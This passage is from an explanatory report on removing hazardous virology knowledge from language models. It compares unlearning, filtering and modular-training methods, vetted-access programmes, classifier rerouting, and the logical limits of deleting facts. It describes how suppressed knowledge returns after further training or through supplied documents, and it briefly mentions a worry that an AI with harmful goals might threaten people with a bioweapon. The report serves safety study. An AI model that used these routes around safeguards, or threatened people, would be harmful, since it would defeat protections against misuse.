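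They then measured whether unlearning had changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups had changed more, or more in the expected direction, than one from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three leading methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses well, but it slightly reduced the model's general abilities.

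For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues tested a much simpler method, for which they specified the weights to change. It scored 0.915, forgot the addresses about as well as SimNPO and did less damage to general abilities. After further training on other people's details, fewer addresses came back than with SimNPO, but the two methods resisted recovery equally well for phone numbers and licences.

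These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Lee and colleagues. Knowing where a model stores knowledge seems to help, but current techniques for finding the location don't work well enough, and an ordinary model may not even store the knowledge in one compact place. That favours deciding where knowledge will go before the model learns it, which Boglioni and colleagues recommend for sensitive data.

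The experiment provides less evidence about adjacent knowledge. In preliminary tests, some methods worked poorly when the details to forget and the details to keep were of the same type. Boglioni and colleagues therefore always paired different types, such as forgetting email addresses while keeping phone numbers. One method, AlphaEdit, could not distinguish similar items, and stronger settings reduced the model's knowledge of both the details to forget and those to keep almost equally. Invented phone numbers are also logically unrelated, whereas the specialist's knowledge of viruses builds on the student's.

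### From Wikipedia biology to virology in larger models

A model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia has hardly any expert virology to remove. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so they used prediction loss instead. Average loss on biology articles reflects how well a model predicts style and common phrases as well as facts, so it doesn't measure whether the model could work through a specialist's problem or whether the student would get a correct answer. The labels also applied to whole articles, and a typical article on a virus could count as either biology or medicine. The experiment therefore measured how removing one broad field affected neighbouring fields, but a developer who wants to keep introductory virology has to separate knowledge within a single field.

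In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on more specialised text and larger models. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The virology text came from biomedical papers. Training on text about one of these subjects always updated that subject's modules, but updated the main network only half the time.

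In models with 800 million weights, switching off modules gave nearly the same losses as training separate models on filtered data. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, while the filtered models did as well as one trained with 85%. Roland and colleagues think that absorption explains the difference but haven't tested this directly.

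Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and both removed a larger share of the unwanted knowledge as the models grew. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning ordinary language, while a large one learns more that is specific to the subject. If so, the Wikipedia experiments may understate how well subjects can be separated. But all the results across model sizes are for models that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The benign text was a broad mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers, and they did not score general biology separately. They warn that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially.

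The largest test, and the only one with exam scores for hazardous biology, started from models that had already been trained. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those the model used more for hazardous papers than for general text. Further training updates only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text. The researchers then remove the new experts and use a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

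| % correct | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP biology after further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights), original | 83.2 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| with RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| with REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, original | 83.4 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| with RMU | 37.4 | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| with REX | 29.6 | 81.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion weights), original | 78.9 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
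| with RMU | 29.2 | 70.0 | 60.8 |
| with REX | 33.6 | 68.7 | 41.3 |

REX's clear advantage is that the removal lasts. Further training on ordinary instructions, without the life-science material, restored most of the hazardous knowledge in the RMU models but much less of it in the REX models.

The collateral loss was no smaller. With its new experts removed, the REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5. Jin and colleagues report a change of less than 3 points, but they compare the REX model with and without those experts. In all three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. That works out to a fall of roughly 20 points on those subjects, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points on the others.

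The fairest comparison is on Gemma 4, where RMU and REX removed similar amounts of hazardous knowledge. The model scored 60.4% on the biology and health subjects after RMU and 59.8% after REX, so moving the knowledge into separate experts protected the closest subjects no better than RMU did. Separation might work better if it began at the start of training, because REX is applied to a model that has already mixed its subjects, and it leaves the attention weights shared. But for biology and its neighbouring subjects, the experiments that masked gradients from the start report only prediction loss, and none gives a separate result for introductory virology.

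## Keeping the knowledge available to approved scientists

A developer that can't remove hazardous virology from a model without damaging related biology knowledge can still limit which users are affected. The public gets a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge or won't use it, while researchers the developer has vetted get a model that has it. This doesn't make removal more precise, but it spares some of the people who would lose most from the damage, provided the developer can identify them.

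### Three ways to serve two groups

In the paper that introduced RMU, Li and colleagues warned that unlearning dual-use science may harm defenders as much as attackers. Where that is a risk, they suggested that a developer serve the unlearned model to everyday users and the original to approved ones, such as virology researchers and security professionals. Both groups would use the model through the developer's servers, so neither would hold the weights. Approved virologists would keep access to everything the original model can do, but a public-health student, who is unlikely to be on the approved list, would get the version that scores no better than guessing on introductory virology.

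*Deep Ignorance* suggests another arrangement, in which everyone uses the same filtered model and trusted users also get a restricted library for it to read. This could work because filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. A developer could give a vaccine group only the papers on its own virus. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use supplied information, they provided the abstract on which each question was based. A virologist's problem may depend on dozens of papers, and a model that never learned the subject could be poor at recognising which ones matter and using them.

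The third arrangement uses selective gradient masking, which produces both versions in one training run. The developer leaves the reserved part of the network on for approved users and removes it for everyone else. This avoids training two models, but approved users might get an impaired version too, since the model that Shilov and colleagues trained was weak at biology even with the reserved part on. A larger reserved part might help. The modular method that Roland and colleagues tested also separates several subjects, so a developer could switch on virology for a virologist and leave cybersecurity off.

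### What Anthropic offers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides users into two groups but doesn't remove the knowledge for either. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos. When someone asks Fable about restricted biology, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers) sends the request to Opus, a less capable model.

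The first version, Fable 5, came out in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked in this way. Anthropic gave its reasons that August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

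Anthropic also argued that harmless and harmful work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request to purify a toxin can't easily identify what the toxin is for.

The August update included a retrained classifier and a more detailed description of benign uses. Fable now answers far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company also blocks some requests it considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

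Professionals can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Members can use Mythos with safeguards adapted to research and development, while its other safeguards stay in place. By September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants, and only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By December, Anthropic had released a successor, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and life-science researchers could apply for access to the new model's advanced capabilities.

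### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI launched a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) describes a research preview for selected enterprise customers, who must be doing legitimate life-science research, working to improve human health, and maintaining strong security and governance controls.

Organisations that don't need the specialised model can apply for a lower tier. OpenAI offers vetted organisations access to its mainline models for biological work, as described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and asks them for additional information about themselves and their intended uses. An older scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. These institutions get more detailed answers on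 dual-use subjects, but OpenAI monitors their use and still blocks help with weapons.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a programme for people who work on defences against biological threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give these defenders a meaningful advantage. According to The Decoder, the company pays the access costs and supports vetted developers building early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines.

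### What blocked requests cost biologists

The available measurements come from the developers and are limited. In August, Anthropic reported that its update had reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% across its products. In September, it gave the same figure for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two figures measure different things, because the first includes requests that the company meant to stop. Anthropic did not say in either case how many requests the classifier caught before or after the change.

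If the launch version rerouted nearly every biology request, an 85% reduction would leave roughly one in seven still rerouted. The share is presumably much higher for a virologist, whose subject is still restricted, and should be much lower for someone asking what a blood test means.

The cost of a rerouted request depends on how much worse the substitute is. Suppose the safeguards reroute a fraction $r$ of a researcher's tasks. If the full model succeeds at a rate $a_{\text{full}}$ and the substitute at $a_{\text{sub}}$, the researcher's average success rate falls by

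$$r\,(a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{sub}}).$$

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and that Opus 5, the model that took over its biology tasks, scored 29.0%. Given that 23.6-point difference, rerouting 2% of a researcher's tasks to Opus 5 would lower the average score by about half a point, and rerouting 50% would lower it by about 12 points. These figures are only illustrative, because the test isn't limited to biology and each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

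An average over many users or tasks hides the loss to a few, just as a pooled MMLU score hides the loss of virology. On the same test in December, Anthropic reported 74.6% for the public Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributed the difference to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance, but that doesn't show that the safeguards barely affect a virology laboratory.

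Protein design better shows what specialists stand to lose. Anthropic had two outside organisations test Mythos 5.1's designs for proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic describes as typical. At those rates, a laboratory would expect to test about two designs for each success instead of seven to ten. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, so the capability is useful for defending against a dangerous pathogen.

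However, the substitute model may be catching up. In Anthropic's later protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with Opus's safeguards off. A laboratory that could use Opus without safeguards would lose little by not having Mythos. But ordinary Opus users also face biology safeguards, and Anthropic lists no protein-design score with those on. These users may now be limited more by the safeguards than by Opus's lower ability.

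This approach is much better for the student than unlearning. Fable will probably answer an introductory question about how a virus spreads, and if the classifier reroutes the question, Opus can still explain the subject. But the knowledge remains in Fable, so this protection depends on the classifier being right every time.

### Complaints from users and scientists

OpenAI gives no figures for the effect of its safeguards, but concedes in its special-access policy that they "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial. Anthropic's restrictions drew more public criticism. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash when users learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biological and chemical research. The critics it mentions were AI researchers, so the backlash is only weak evidence of how much the restrictions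 hindered biology laboratories.

*Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that biology "should not be limited to the companies that can pay for it", and gives rare-disease treatments as an example of what others could develop. But a small group seems more likely to have trouble qualifying for access than paying for it. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million input tokens, less than the $10 that Anthropic charged for the public Fable 5.1 in September.

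Axios reports that an international group of more than 100 scientists has also called for stronger controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems. Biologists have an interest both in capable models and in preventing a deliberate epidemic, and they don't all weigh the two the same way.

### Who is left out

The rules favour people who belong to established institutions. A doctoral student has no service agreement with OpenAI, and a new company may have neither a biosafety committee nor anyone to document its security controls. Researchers in poorer countries are likely to face these problems more often. In September, laboratories outside the United States couldn't get Mythos 5.1 however good their controls were, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit international partners.

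Anthropic has tried to widen access to its other models. Its *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers around the world. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution must apply and can then add other members, including students. But when the offer opened in August 2026, biologists and chemists could use only Opus-class models. The offer made AI cheaper for these scientists but did not give them the capability that the safeguards withheld.

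By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may be a problem for an approved laboratory with confidential results. Anthropic has developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead. Approved users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of export controls, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government agreed.

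Vetting can turn away a harmless researcher or admit a dangerous one. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons. A real scientific career is therefore not enough evidence of good intentions. That gives programmes a reason to examine the proposed work and keep monitoring after approval, although both make access slower and more burdensome for legitimate researchers.

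### Models with public weights

All of these arrangements require the developer to control who uses the complete model. That control ends when the developer publishes the full weights, because anyone can then run or change a copy and nobody can recall it. A classifier on the developer's servers can't check requests to copies that run elsewhere.

A developer could instead publish a reduced version and keep the complete one on its servers. With selective gradient masking, the developer would delete the reserved part before release. With filtering, it could release the same model that approved scientists use, as long as it kept the restricted library private. Scientists without approval would still have to use the reduced model, so its collateral loss would matter as much as before.

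Access controls may also become less useful over time. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. If another developer publishes a model with the same biological knowledge, both excluded researchers and the people the vetting was meant to stop can use it.

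## Which losses are unavoidable in principle

Giving approved scientists a separate model changes who suffers from a removal but doesn't make the removal more precise. Suppose a perfect editing tool could delete any single fact from a model and leave all the others untouched. Overlapping weights would no longer matter, but a developer might still have to give up harmless knowledge, because some facts serve both harmful and harmless work, and some hazardous conclusions follow from harmless facts. Deletion also wouldn't stop the model from using a missing fact when a user supplies it, and preventing that would mean damaging the model's ability to read.

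### Facts that serve both uses

If an attacker and a vaccine researcher need the same fact, deleting it takes it from both. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Fabien Roger, 2024) gives an example from computer security. A model that can help students in capture-the-flag contests, where they practise breaking into systems, can also help a criminal. Roger thinks that removing information won't solve this and that probably nothing will, because it is so hard to know what a user intends. Deleting such knowledge can also make the model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to recognise and avoid similar ones elsewhere.

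The usual reply is that serious harm requires specifics that few benign users need. Suppose a harmful project requires every fact in a set $H$, and benign users need the facts in a set $B$. The developer can then stop the project by deleting any one fact that is in $H$ but not in $B$, and benign users lose nothing they need. Benign users must lose something only if every fact in $H$ is also in $B$.

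This reply works well for the public-health student, who needs to know how a virus spreads between hosts but not how a laboratory alters it. It is weaker for the vaccine researcher, who may need everything an attacker needs. Whether the loss is avoidable therefore depends on whose work the developer counts as benign. The reply also depends on the harmful project having only one route to success. If there are several, each requiring its own set of facts, the developer has to block all of them, and one may require only facts that benign users need.

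### Conclusions that follow from harmless facts

Deleting a fact achieves little if the model can work it out again from what remains. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s by asking what else a person has to give up to stop believing something. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave what became the standard answer, an operation called contraction. Contraction removes a sentence from a set of beliefs so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it, and it should remove as little else as possible.

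A later paper on language models illustrates the difficulty with an example. Let $p$ be "Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit" and $q$ be "Mount Fuji is a volcano". Someone believes $p$ and also believes "if $p$ then $q$", because volcanic activity forms such craters. If this person gives up only $q$, the other two beliefs still imply it. To remove $q$, the person must also give up either $p$ or "if $p$ then $q$".

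Logic doesn't determine which. One minimal solution keeps $p$ and drops the rule, and the other keeps the rule and drops $p$. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls these solutions remainders. In the standard theory, a selection function $\gamma$ picks the best of them, and the person keeps whatever the chosen ones have in common:

$$K \div q = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp q).$$

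Here $K$ is the original set of beliefs, $K \perp q$ is the collection of remainders, and $K \div q$ is the result. A person who prefers one remainder loses either the crater or the rule. But a person who rates both remainders equally keeps only what they share, and so loses both the crater and the rule, which is more than logic requires.

Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power first. Laws of nature should usually survive longer than single observations. By this standard the person should forget the crater, because the rule applies to many other mountains. The same ordering would favour the student, since introductory courses teach general principles and hazardous work depends more on particulars. But a hiker on Mount Fuji would rather know about the crater. A developer who must delete one of two harmless facts is also choosing which harmless users lose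 something.

Most conclusions have more than one line of support. Call each set of facts that together imply the target a path. The developer has to delete at least one fact from every path, so the smallest possible loss is

$$L^{*} = \min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} v(t), \qquad \text{where } C \cap P \neq \varnothing \text{ for every path } P.$$

In this formula, $C$ is the set of supporting facts the developer deletes, and $v(t)$ is the value of fact $t$ to benign users. If every path contains a fact that no benign user needs, $L^{*}$ is zero. If one path consists entirely of useful facts, some loss is unavoidable however good the method. If there are ten paths and no two of them share a fact, the developer must delete at least ten supporting facts.

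### Tests of deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) tests whether existing methods can achieve "deep unlearning", which means removing a fact along with enough supporting facts that it can't be deduced from what remains. In the paper's example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that forgets this may still know that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, so anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the target.

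Researchers invented 100 people and taught four language models 400 facts about these people's family relationships and 300 about their lives, such as their jobs and birthplaces. They also wrote 48 rules, such as that if a woman's husband is a child's father, the child is hers. They then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

For more than half the facts, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different sets of deletions that would remove the fact, with every deletion in each set needed. Removing a single fact could require deleting more than ten facts.

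They scored each method on how much of a sufficient set it removed and how many of the other facts the model kept. No method averaged 80% on both measures with any of the models. The best result was for gradient ascent on Llama 2, where the model kept 77% of the other facts after losing at least 80% of a sufficient set. Removing only the target caused little damage.

Most of that loss was not logically necessary. The second score excludes the facts the method had to delete, so all the damage it measures is extra. Even a dozen required deletions would be less than 2% of the 700 facts, whereas gradient ascent destroyed about 23% of the rest, or roughly 160. The damage was also worse for facts close to the target. In the two larger models, gradient ascent left over 80% of the biographical facts intact but only about 60% of the family relationships.

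The Mount Fuji example comes from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), in which Wei, Niu and colleagues used real facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They made each of two models unlearn 200 facts drawn from a large database built partly from Wikipedia. They then gave the related facts that the model still held to another language model, which judged from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the unlearned fact. When the judge could use related facts, measured forgetting shrank by at least 20% in most tests and by over 30% in more than half.

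One of their examples concerns the architecture firm B+H Architects, which designed Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was unsure of this fact, but it retained the information that the firm was known for its connection with a property company and that this company owned Brookfield Place. From this, the judge inferred the missing fact. The inference is a good guess rather than a deduction, because a firm can work for a company without designing all its buildings. Probable inferences like this one give a removed fact many more lines of support than strict deduction would, though each is less reliable.

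Wei and colleagues found that methods that preserved most neighbouring facts usually preserved the supporting facts too. This isn't inevitable, since in one of their tests a Llama model gave the same answers as before on 94% of neighbouring facts but retained only 6% of the supporting ones.

Some of the same researchers then tried to choose the deletions more carefully. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested two larger models on 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter books. They compared deleting only the targets, deleting the targets and all the supporting facts they could find, and deleting the targets and the set of facts that cut every path they had found with the least estimated loss. They had no direct measure of a fact's value to users, so they counted deleting a fact as a greater loss when the model was more confident about it.

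The table gives their results for NPO combined with training on a retain set. The forgetting score is 1 if unlearning broke every path and 0 if the model is as confident in the paths as before. The other columns give the share of neighbouring facts, excluding those that support the target, for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| What they deleted | Qwen3.5, forgetting | Qwen3.5, neighbours unchanged | Gemma 4, forgetting | Gemma 4, neighbours unchanged |
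|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

In the best case, on Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the extra forgetting with a small part of the extra damage. With the other four methods, Qwen gave unchanged answers on 75% to 78% of neighbouring facts after the minimum cut, compared with 65% to 74% after Wang and colleagues deleted all the support. In these tests, unlearning could change all the model's weights. Qwen's overall MMLU score was 81.8% before unlearning and stayed between 80.6% and 82.0% afterwards, so this usual measure of collateral loss would not have shown the damage.

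The approach also worked less well with more targets. Averaged over the five methods, Qwen's forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A scientific field contains many more than 200 facts, and nobody will have thought to look for some of the paths to them.

All three experiments used knowledge with unusually strong logical or factual links. In a family tree, nearly every relationship can be deduced from others. Fewer facts in virology can be deduced this way, so the experiments probably overstate how much harmless virology a developer would have to delete solely because it implies hazardous facts.

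### How much a model can work out

The theory of contraction assumes a perfect reasoner who believes everything that follows from their beliefs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an unrealistic idealisation. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended it by saying that the belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, not what they actually believe. A model that holds $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" is committed to $q$ in Levi's sense, but that commitment poses no danger if neither the model nor its user ever infers $q$.

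Language models often fail to draw conclusions when they have to answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including Llama 3 8B, that learned invented facts and then had to combine two facts without writing out any reasoning. They failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was real.

More recent models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died.

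| Correct without written reasoning | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. But these figures understate what a model can derive in ordinary use, where it can write out and check its reasoning. Newer models are also available. The user can also do some of the reasoning, as in the family experiment, where the danger was that somebody would extract two facts and combine them.

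Better reasoning makes the unavoidable loss larger. A model that can follow longer chains of inference can work out a removed fact in more ways, and the developer has to block each of them. A removal that is sufficient for one model may therefore be insufficient for a successor that reasons better, even if both learned from the same text.

Deduction still needs premises, and the general principles in a virology textbook are compatible with many different experimental results. Virologists therefore mostly have to learn how a particular virus behaves by experiment. If a hazardous finding doesn't follow from the harmless facts, the perfect tool can delete it without affecting them. Roger accordingly lists virology among the subjects that would be very hard for a model to rediscover from scratch. He contrasts it with known classes of software vulnerability and known methods of persuasion, which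 he thinks a model could probably work out given enough time.

Roger asserts this without testing it. The low scores of the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* offer some support, since those models evidently couldn't reconstruct much hazardous biology from their filtered training data. But the models were too weak to show what a model that can reason for hours could work out.

A strong model might also compare related viruses to guess what it can't deduce. An unreliable guess is of little use to someone who needs the right answer at once, but it could help someone with a laboratory decide what to test. Virology is harder to derive than a family tree, but nobody has measured how much hazardous virology a current model could recover from harmless biology.

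### When the user supplies the knowledge

A model can reason with a fact it doesn't remember if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Similarly, when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 trivia questions with tables of the facts it needed, and repeated both the tables and the question, it answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly and more than three-quarters of the four-step ones. He notes that this is essentially a matching exercise, but the same model had done poorly when it had to recall the facts itself.

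A developer can train a model so that it can't use hazardous text, but the model may then also fail on harmless papers in the same field. Those papers share many terms and concepts with the hazardous text, and the model reads both with the same skills. RMU and circuit breaking both caused failures of this kind.

The other option is to leave the model's reading ability alone and accept that an attacker who has the right paper can get help with it. How much this matters depends on what the attacker already knows, because finding the right papers and recognising what is missing from them is part of an expert's work. A model that can search the web may do that part too, in which case removing hazardous knowledge from the model offers much less protection.

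Contraction theory contains a related tension. One of its rules, called Recovery, requires that a person who gives up a belief and then accepts it again should regain everything lost along the way:

$$K \subseteq (K \div q) + q.$$

The rule is meant to prevent unnecessary losses, but it is the most disputed part of the theory. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later says that she had a child, the reader shouldn't go back to believing that she had both a son and a daughter.

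Recovery describes the developer's difficulty well, even if it may be a poor rule for people. A removal that causes very little collateral loss leaves the model with nearly all the knowledge needed to understand the missing piece, so one supplied document could restore much of the dangerous ability.

A developer can partly escape the dilemma by checking prompts with a separate system, as Anthropic does, which leaves the model's reading ability intact. Roger also says that developers need something other than removal, such as monitoring, to handle text that users supply. A separate system still has to distinguish harmful papers from harmless ones, and it offers no protection once the weights are public.

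### Two views of dual-use removal

Barez and colleagues conclude that these problems inherently limit how well unlearning can control dangerous abilities. They distinguish knowledge, such as a specific fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. Each piece may be harmless, so the developer may have no particular text to put in the forget set. They also argue that the same knowledge can be safe in one context and dangerous in another, and that a change to the weights can't easily reflect this difference. They think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where the developer can identify exactly which data to remove. For dangerous abilities, they think it can only be one part of a broader safety framework.

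They argue that a model might combine the harmless knowledge it retains to work out how to make a chemical or attack software. The general point is sound, but they report no experiment that measures this, so they don't show how often it applies. The argument is strongest for fields like programming, where people can do a lot with general skill, and weaker for fields that depend on experimental results.

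Roger is more hopeful, though not about existing methods. He and Aghyad Deeb made models unlearn sets of unrelated facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. If a fact is truly gone, retraining on unrelated facts shouldn't bring it back. But with every method they tried, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining was well over half its original level. Roger concluded that current unlearning is much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

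He nevertheless thinks removal is possible in principle, and he would remove biology, particularly virology, from some models. He worries partly about misuse and partly that an AI system with harmful goals of its own might threaten people with a biological weapon. He imagines a developer producing several variants of a model, each with different knowledge. An assistant that only writes software could lose all its knowledge of biology, including introductory virology, and its users would hardly notice.

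That proposal avoids the problem of adjacent knowledge instead of solving it, and it wouldn't help a student or a doctor who needs one general-purpose model. Roger also warns that filtering, the main alternative to unlearning, might make a large model worse at related tasks if the filter is strict enough to stop the model from guessing the forbidden facts.

Roger agrees with Barez and colleagues that removal can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, rediscovering forbidden knowledge, or learning it from the prompt. He expects rediscovery and learning from the prompt to become bigger problems as AI improves, and doesn't think removal would contain a radically superintelligent system. They disagree about how much protection ignorance gives in the meantime. For virology, this depends on how much a model can rediscover, which neither side measured.

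### Logical and contingent losses

A loss is logical if it would occur even with the perfect editing tool, and contingent if the tool would prevent it.

| Source of the loss | Type | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that serve both uses | Logical | Whether benign users need everything that the harm requires |
| Conclusions that follow from harmless facts | Logical | Whether every path includes a fact that nobody benign needs, and how well the model and its user reason |
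| Entanglement | Contingent | How training arranges knowledge in the weights |
| Imprecise boundaries | Contingent | How accurately the developer labels what to remove and what to keep |

Damage to a model's use of supplied text belongs in the same category as the loss of shared facts, because benign and hazardous uses of that text rely on the same skill. This loss occurs only if the developer decides to prevent the misuse inside the model.

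Entanglement is contingent because researchers can change it without changing the subject matter, as Wybitul and colleagues did with their six models. It was also contingent in the small network used earlier to illustrate overlap. That network couldn't lose the hazardous answer and keep both harmless ones because it had only two inputs, and a third input used only for the hazardous fact would have removed this limit.

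In practice, entanglement can be hard to tell from derivability. A network trained on no text about a particular virus may still answer a question about it correctly because the question resembles others in its training data. This is overlap in the weights, but also a kind of inference from harmless knowledge. Training a second model without the hazardous text can help separate the two. If that model still gives the hazardous answer, the harmless text was enough to produce it, and storing the hazardous text separately wouldn't have prevented it.

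Imprecise boundaries are partly a technical problem, which finer filters such as Rathi and Radford's can reduce. But even a perfect tool would remove whatever the developer chose to remove. If the developer decides that research on viral vectors is too dangerous for the public, gene-therapy researchers lose knowledge they need, and better unlearning or filtering cannot restore it.
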